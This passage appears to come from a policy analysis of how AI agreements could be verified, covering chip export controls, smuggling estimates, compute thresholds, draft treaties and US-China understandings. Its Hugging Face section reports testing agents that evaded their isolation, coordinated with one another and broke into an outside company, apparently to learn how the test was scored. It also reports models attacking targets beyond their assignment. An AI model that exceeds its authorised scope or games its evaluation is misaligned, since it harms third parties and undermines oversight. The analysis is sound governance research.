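The H20 exposed a different weakness. The rule restricted the speed of each chip but not how many a customer could buy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States began to require a licence in April 2025. A limit on total H100-equivalents would have counted all of this computing power. The United States lifted the restriction that July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

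In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the rules further. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. Under the revision, a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The 50% limit protects an American lead in that product, but it doesn't cap China's computing power, because China's permitted total would double if American purchases doubled.

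BIS fixed its first metric in about a year, while fixes to past arms treaties took 8 to 27 years. BIS could move quickly because it needed nobody's consent. It also refused requests for a long delay before new controls took effect, arguing that six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Under a treaty, the state that benefits from a gap would have to agree to close it, and everyone would see the change coming during the negotiations.

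### Smuggling

The controls have also tested how well governments can follow chips after a sale. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations and found allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in chips to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

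Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, a good deal of smuggling surely never comes to light. Epoch AI estimates the true total in two ways:

- The first starts from the known cases and adjusts for those that nobody has discovered. Its central guess is that 25% of diversion comes to light, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.
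- The second starts from the grey market inside China, multiplying the number of dealers by how many chips each one sells. It gives a median of 700,000.

Combining the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

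An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built its figure on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on the same work. A mistaken assumption about dealers could have affected all three.

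Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap, which researchers found without any site visits, is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group, also used Chinese government records to trace restricted chips, some of which universities and research institutions had probably acquired directly. These methods work because selling the chips is legal in China, so officials there have little reason to falsify the records, but a state that had promised not to import chips would have a strong reason to falsify them.

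By Epoch AI's median estimate, the smuggled chips could fill six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. That is a poor record for chips, which look like the easiest thing for a treaty to verify. But there was no registry of the kind Shavit proposes, and the importing country had not promised to help. The figures are best read as showing what happens when a government relies on sellers to police their customers. A treaty with a registry should do better against dealers, although a state that broke the treaty would have more resources than any dealer.

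### Renting instead of buying

Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that until recently seemed lawful. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the seller ships nothing to the user. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. A perfect record of each chip's location would have shown full compliance even though the companies that the controls were meant to restrict were getting the computing power.

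The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had noticed the problem of remote access by October 2023, when it asked cloud companies for advice on customer checks. It issued a rule in November 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

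The rule requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

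The limit is low by the standards of AI training. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But the limit applies to each data centre, or group of linked ones, so a customer might rent just under 750 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Ansari warns that customers can split their work this way and that preventing it requires cloud companies to share information.

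The November rule counts separate data centres as one if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". This fixes a gap in the earlier controls on supercomputers, because developers can now train one model at several sites. Under those controls, BIS defined a supercomputer partly by the space it occupied, at most 41,600 cubic feet, and explained that computers connected over long distances through the internet did not qualify. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November rule also covers data centres that train models for Chinese companies, so an intermediary cannot simply do the training and hand over the result.

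WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an exporter must presume a violation if a foreign data centre refuses to say enough about its customers or cannot do so. This presumption would also be useful in a treaty. It shifts the burden of proof from the inspector to the owner of the chips, which helps with the problem of proving a negative, but a great power would be much less likely than a data centre company to accept it.

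The rule exempts data centres that only run systems for recommending products or content, if the exporter reports them. Sparing this harmless work matches the rule more closely to the risk, but it also makes the rule harder to check, because the same chips could do something else the next day. WilmerHale also doubts whether BIS has the legal power to impose all of this. BIS had backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has passed such a bill, but it has not become law.

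The November rule also ended the one American export control on models rather than hardware, a control the government never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes this control, which dated from January 2025 and covered the weights of certain advanced closed models.

### Compute thresholds in EU and US law

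The EU AI Act uses compute as an initial filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommend. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it may pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

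The Act allows for correction when the threshold catches a harmless model or misses a dangerous one. Under Article 52, a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a large impact on the market. After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

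Both corrections depend on information about the model itself. A company that wants to sell in Europe will usually supply it, but a rival state may not.

Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission update the threshold as technology changes but sets no formula for doing so. The figure was still 10²⁵ when Ansari reviewed the law in April 2026. Erben and colleagues, whose study does not represent the Commission's position, had recommended raising it almost a year earlier. They say their advice would probably have been different had they written it a year before they did. A regulator can tolerate a threshold that has become too low, since the main drawback is extra paperwork for companies whose models are no longer among the most advanced.

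The United States briefly had a higher threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. This lower threshold for one dangerous field made the rule more relevant to risk, and it was no harder to calculate.

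The order also required companies to report clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so the rules for facilities and training runs applied to projects of roughly the same size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can administer this kind of reporting, but not that they would get accurate reports from a company that wanted to mislead them.

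European regulators also depend on the companies' own figures, and Ansari finds no independent technical check in the EU, the United States or Britain, where testing is voluntary. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two estimates of the compute used in the same training run. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and the other uses the size of the model and its training data. Suppose a company reports 2,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, which gives 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it also reports 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the second method gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is close enough to be believable. This comparison would catch careless mistakes and clumsy false reports. A company that invented all the figures together could easily make them agree, so the check is much stronger if a cloud provider supplies the chip and training-time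 figures.

### Thresholds that companies judge themselves

Several AI companies set capability thresholds for their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. According to its *Path to Astra*, it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level on 1 September. The capability thresholds distinguished between the two models and specified the danger. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have treated them alike, though OpenAI has not published the figures needed to be sure.

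Astra reached the highest level, but OpenAI still began to roll it out two days later. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced requests. Whether this is enough depends on how well the restrictions work. A treaty that used the same threshold would have to specify what happens when a model crosses it, because one government could interpret "Critical" as requiring a ban and another as requiring only a list of approved customers.

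Outside tests broadly support OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as more dangerous than its predecessors. TNW reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra in a simulation with the cyber safeguards off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result reflects both ability and willingness, so it does not establish where the line between High and Critical should be.

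In June, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings may be correct, since helping a capable group is different from enabling a new kind of weapon. But the conclusion depends on Anthropic's judgement of how much help is too much, and a rival state could disagree based on the same test results.

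Companies also write the rules they apply. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to the news site Semafor. Company thresholds can still have consequences. OpenAI accepted delays and extra restrictions by classifying Astra as Critical, and Reuters reported that it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions went against OpenAI's commercial interests, which makes them more credible than a finding that a model is safe to sell. A government judging its own military models would face different pressures and would not normally publish the result.

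### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to METR to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

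The case is a useful test of the five treaty objects because the harm was real and happened before anyone released a product. The table is partly conjecture because no such treaty existed and OpenAI has not published every detail.

| Treaty object | What monitoring would probably have recorded in July |
|---|---|
| Chips | The declared number, in the declared places |
| Facilities | A data centre in ordinary use |
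| Training runs | A large run that had already taken place |
| Models | A known model under test, if the treaty required registration before release |
| Capabilities | Strong cyber ability, if the results arrived in time |

Running 1,200 agents takes little hardware by the standards of a leading developer. Even with three H100s each, they would need only 3,600, and in practice many agents can share a chip. Neither the electricity supply nor the chip inventory would have distinguished the attack from routine testing. A compute threshold might have flagged the underlying model for scrutiny months earlier, but it could not have shown what the agents were doing that week.

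A capability threshold comes closest, because the test was meant to measure the ability that caused the harm. But the harm occurred during that test. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, when it said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A treaty that requires states to test for dangerous capabilities would therefore need rules on how they contain the models during the tests.

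The dates show a problem for any system based on self-reporting. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI was honest and had full access to its own records, but it took until the 20th, nine days after the attack began, to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. A duty to report incidents would have had no effect during that time, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

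What would have prevented the attack is much less certain. A strict cap on training compute might have kept agents this capable from existing in 2026, but better methods might have produced them below the cap. An independent evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed the unauthorised messages, or might have trusted the same isolation that OpenAI did. Before a test, inspectors could check whether the computers had any physical connection to the outside world. That check would be fairly easy and closely related to the danger, but it would cover only tests that a state had declared.

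## Draft agreements: which proxies they accept and what they give up

Governments built export controls and reporting rules from powers they already had, while researchers drafting a new treaty can propose limits on anything. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, and the four that set numerical limits all limit training compute. The drafters know that compute is a proxy, but they accept it for different reasons.

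### Reasons for settling for compute

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write that a treaty might ideally restrict dangerous development itself, perhaps by approving a new system only after its developer had made a safety case, a structured argument that the system will not cause serious harm. They call this "a difficult goal to discuss" while researchers understand AI safety so poorly, so they ask instead how inspectors could verify that known data centres are not carrying out large training runs. They say they chose their example goals mainly to illustrate the available verification methods, not because these goals are the most desirable, which justifies studying such a rule but not adopting it.

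*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, limits training by compute because developers can estimate it in advance. Scher and his colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training starts. They need a measure that is available beforehand because the treaty is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built. Once a state has such a model, a treaty would also have to control inference, which takes far fewer chips and requires more intrusive inspections.

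*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection to capability tests, that they don't address unknown ways a model could go wrong. It calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. A compute limit has the advantage of working without a list of dangers, but someone still has to decide where to set it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues do use capability tests to update the compute limit. An expert panel would follow scores on a broad set of ability tests and lower the limit when a new model matched the best earlier score with less compute. For example, if the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP and a model needed only a fifth of the usual compute, the panel might reduce the limit to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These updates would respond to actual progress, whereas a fixed schedule relies on a forecast. But a state that discovered a more efficient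 method would have a reason to hide it, since revealing it would lower everyone's limit. The panel would then react mainly to methods that developers had published.

### Limits a thousandfold apart

The other two proposals with numerical limits are *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in all four. The table's last column adds how many H100s a hidden project would need, running at 40% of peak speed, to reach the banned level within a year.

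| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight begins at | Rules for clusters | H100s needed to reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, with monitoring | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 79 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | 790 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, with a licence | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ | 79,000 |
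| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, with a licence | Licence from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ | 79,000 |

The second row is uncertain because descriptions of the 10²⁵ limit differ. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, above which a project would face closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, later listed it as a ban.

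The limits on cluster speed also make the two highest bans stricter than they seem. A cluster of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is about as fast as 10,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed. At 40% of that speed, it would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so *A Narrow Path* in effect limits a single cluster to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The fastest cluster Aguirre permits could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months.

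There is still a large gap between a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have allowed GPT-5, and one at 10²⁴, which would have blocked DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴). The MIRI draft deliberately sets its limit below the compute used to train some existing models. Its drafters say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that a limit set too high could have a massive negative effect. They also want a buffer against algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a thousandfold margin lasts three years.

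The choice between the limits depends on whether it is worse to allow dangerous models or to ban harmless ones. Let p be the chance that models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP would cause a disaster, D the damage from that disaster, and B the benefit of the harmless models in the same range. If every state complies, the lower limit is better when p × D is greater than B. If p is 1%, for example, D must be more than 100 times B. The MIRI drafters have human extinction in mind, so they consider D large enough to justify the lower limit even when p is small. Someone who thinks p is one in a million, or who expects those models to cure major diseases, could reasonably prefer the higher limit.

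States may not comply, however, and the lower limit is harder to enforce because 79 chips are easier to hide than 79,000. Suppose the lower limit prevents only a fifth of the disasters it targets because secret projects escape detection. States that obey still lose the full benefit of the harmless models, so the disaster would now have to be more than 500 times as bad to justify the lower limit.

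MIRI's draft agreement requires monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, although its drafters acknowledge that small clusters are hard to find. They estimate that 16 H100s working at 8-bit precision could reach the monitoring threshold for training, 10²² FLOP, in a week but would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban begins. Breaking the ban with a cluster of that size would therefore be impractical.

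A treaty can also leave out whatever inspectors can't yet detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests out of its ban because they were hard to detect. The MIRI drafters suggest a similar staged option, in which states would declare and centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those above 10,000 within the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. But this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide their chips.

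### What a low limit costs and what it misses

The low limit brings harmless work under foreign inspection. The first training stage of the weather model FourCastNet 3 took at most about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve such a run in writing, after getting access to its code and data. The draft reduces this burden by letting its technical body exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, or presume approval for them. These exemptions depend on purpose, so they bring back the problem of checking what the chips are actually used for. The drafters also admit that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI and the United States' technological lead, and would risk leaks of sensitive information.

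A limit on new training runs also leaves older models in use. The MIRI drafters count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these have public weights. The draft does not try to stop people from running them, but it bans post-training them with more than 10²³ FLOP, because preventing large modifications is easier than preventing use.

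The post-training limit would have affected the reasoning methods that appeared in 2024 and 2025. If pre-training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its reinforcement learning took about a fifth of that, or six times the limit. A developer could still have done a sixth of that reinforcement learning within the limit, and may have gained much of the improvement. The limit does not cover better prompts or software around the model, because these do not change the model's weights.

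The MIRI draft compensates for some of these gaps with a general ban on states developing artificial superintelligence by any means. It defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a general ban with set quantities. The presumption saves inspectors from having to prove intent, but it also treats a careless company that exceeds the limits as if it were trying to build superintelligence.

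Limits could also be adjusted much faster under the draft than under past arms treaties. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A state that benefited from a gap could therefore reopen it by blocking approval, but only after the gap had been closed for 30 days and the other side had seen that state object.

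### Restricting research to protect the compute limit

Algorithmic progress weakens a compute limit, so the MIRI draft restricts research as well. Holmström and Milgrom's model supports covering such alternatives.

The drafters give three reasons. The first is that gradual progress would eventually let consumer computers train dangerous models. The second is that progress can come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate they assume. A similar discovery while a treaty is in force could make its limit far too high with little warning. The third is that a different approach to AI might need much less compute from the start.

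The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable, or much cheaper in compute
- methods for training one model across many scattered sites
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

More efficient chips and training spread across many sites would make violations easier to hide, so restricting them protects both verification and the compute limit. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

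The restrictions could be useful without stopping all research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that criminalizing the restricted research would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to effort. If the compute needed for a given capability would otherwise fall tenfold a year, cutting effort to 10% would lengthen the time for a hundredfold drop from two years to 20. If it would otherwise fall threefold a year, the same drop would take 42 years instead of about four. The parties would then have time to adjust a compute limit through ordinary diplomacy.

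This calculation is probably too optimistic. The people who ignored the law would not be a random tenth of researchers. They might work for a government that gave them chips, protection and the best published ideas to start from. Progress also may not slow in proportion to the number of researchers, because a smaller group would pursue the most promising ideas first.

### Can inspectors check research?

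Scher lists 28 ways to help verify research restrictions. The most troubling evidence is Barnett's earlier finding that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s at 40% of peak speed can perform that many operations in less than four days.

Both figures are below the MIRI draft's monitoring thresholds of 16 H100-equivalents and 10²² FLOP. Even perfect enforcement of its compute rules would therefore still allow the kind of experiments that produced about half of these innovations. Lowering the chip threshold to 4 would cover more experiments, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find even 8-chip clusters.

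Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, however, so researchers have to test them in bigger runs. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some major innovations help much more at larger scale, which is another reason small experiments are often not enough. A secret team that discovered a better method would eventually want a large cluster, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors, or an automated system, check the code of declared training runs for new methods. A new method would be evidence of forbidden research even if nobody had found the laboratory. The check fails if the team also has a large hidden cluster, or if the method works so well that a small one is enough.

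Most of the 28 measures apply only to people or chips that inspectors already know about. Twelve cover declared organisations, including resident auditors, automated code reviews, and statements of compliance signed by several employees. Another five apply to declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Only eight target secret projects. Of these, Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising. Both are ready to use, and a whistleblower can reveal a project too small for any satellite to find. American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines they collect and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

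There are many people to watch, but inspectors could regularly interview the technical researchers at leading AI companies. The MIRI drafters estimate that there are about 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge. Inspectors could not regularly interview this last group, and a new approach to AI might come from someone in it.

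Human researchers may also matter less by the time a treaty exists. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by then, perhaps all of it. Inspectors could monitor an AI system far more closely than they could ethically monitor a person. But a state can copy an AI system that does research and run it in secret, and the copy will not report the violation as a human researcher might.

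For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. They could house both the experiments and the AI systems that design them. States would restrict research to keep a compute limit meaningful, but they could enforce the restriction only if they already knew where nearly all the chips were. Scher is unsure how easy verification would be. The restrictions look most useful against companies and universities, which mostly obey the law, and least useful against a government determined to cheat.

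Unlike chip counts, these measures also let a government read researchers' code, control their publications and monitor their devices, and it could use those powers against critics or legitimate science. Scher acknowledges this and notes that whistleblower programmes pose much less risk than most of the other measures.

### Promises about behaviour

Other proposals prohibit dangerous behaviour instead of limiting compute. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that the United States and China define such red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models. Red lines target the harm much more directly than a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP does. They also stay relevant when algorithms improve, because an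 attack remains forbidden even if it takes less compute.

The two countries have since reached one understanding of this kind, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

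The US-China understanding on human control of military AI has no text against which anyone could judge a violation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments still have to decide which military actions are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

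These gaps would be difficult to close even with good will. Suppose a computer proposes 200 targets and an officer approves each one after five seconds. A human was involved in every decision, but the computer effectively made most of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands. To check that humans were really making those decisions, a foreign inspector would have to watch a rival's officers at work during a conflict. A peacetime inspection would prove little, because a system that waits for approval might differ from one that doesn't only by a software setting.

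### Exchange without verification

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, proposes that technical experts from the two governments meet regularly, without trying to verify anything yet. Each side would share how it tests models for a few dangers and how it reduces them, initially covering cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would promise anything in return for a concession. Export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. Red lines might follow once the two sides had built some trust.

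One model for a draft agreement is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each president thought this restraint was in his own country's interest and did not make it conditional on the other's. They negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Verification matters much less for such restraint, because a state gains little by breaking a rule it would follow anyway.

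Coe and Vaynman's model gives the same result. With the invented values used earlier (a 10% chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and a cost of 1 for trying), an attempt isn't worth making if being armed is worth less than 10, so the state refrains even if nobody is watching.

Two presidents can agree on this much quickly, but it doesn't restrain anyone who wants to act differently. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reviewed earlier failures in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets through hacking with the intent of helping their companies compete. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Having a channel for talks also doesn't guarantee that both sides will use it. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023,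 the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Kimmel reports that American critics of such talks also object that China may want long negotiations that change nothing, and may understand words such as "safe" and "controllable" differently. He considers these fair points but still favours talks on dangers that threaten both countries. He asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible topics. The seven former US officials who had negotiated with China thought only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software had a better than even chance of productive talks. The six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks were more hopeful on nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and comes mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but it suggests that experience of official negotiations lowers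 expectations.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the examples involve different incentives. A government can gain by breaking a promise not to steal trade secrets, but keeping terrorists from using its models to make a pathogen protects its own people whether or not its rival does the same. Technical exchange suits problems like the pathogen case. It could also have helped with accidents such as the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI did not intend the harm and might have used a warning from someone who had seen similar behaviour. It would do little about a race to build more capable models, in which each side fears that the other will win if it holds back.

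The exchange could still prepare for a stricter treaty. If experts from both countries compared their tests for several years, they might agree on which results are dangerous, and a capability threshold would require that agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander do not give this as a reason for the exchange, and they want the talks kept separate from any binding treaty. They also note that in Geneva in 2024 the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade.

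The November understanding has features of both kinds of problem. Neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake, which gives both some reason to keep people in charge even without inspections. But Liao says that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A commander who expects the enemy to remove human approval will be tempted to remove it first. The promise is therefore most likely to hold in peacetime, when breaking it would bring little advantage.
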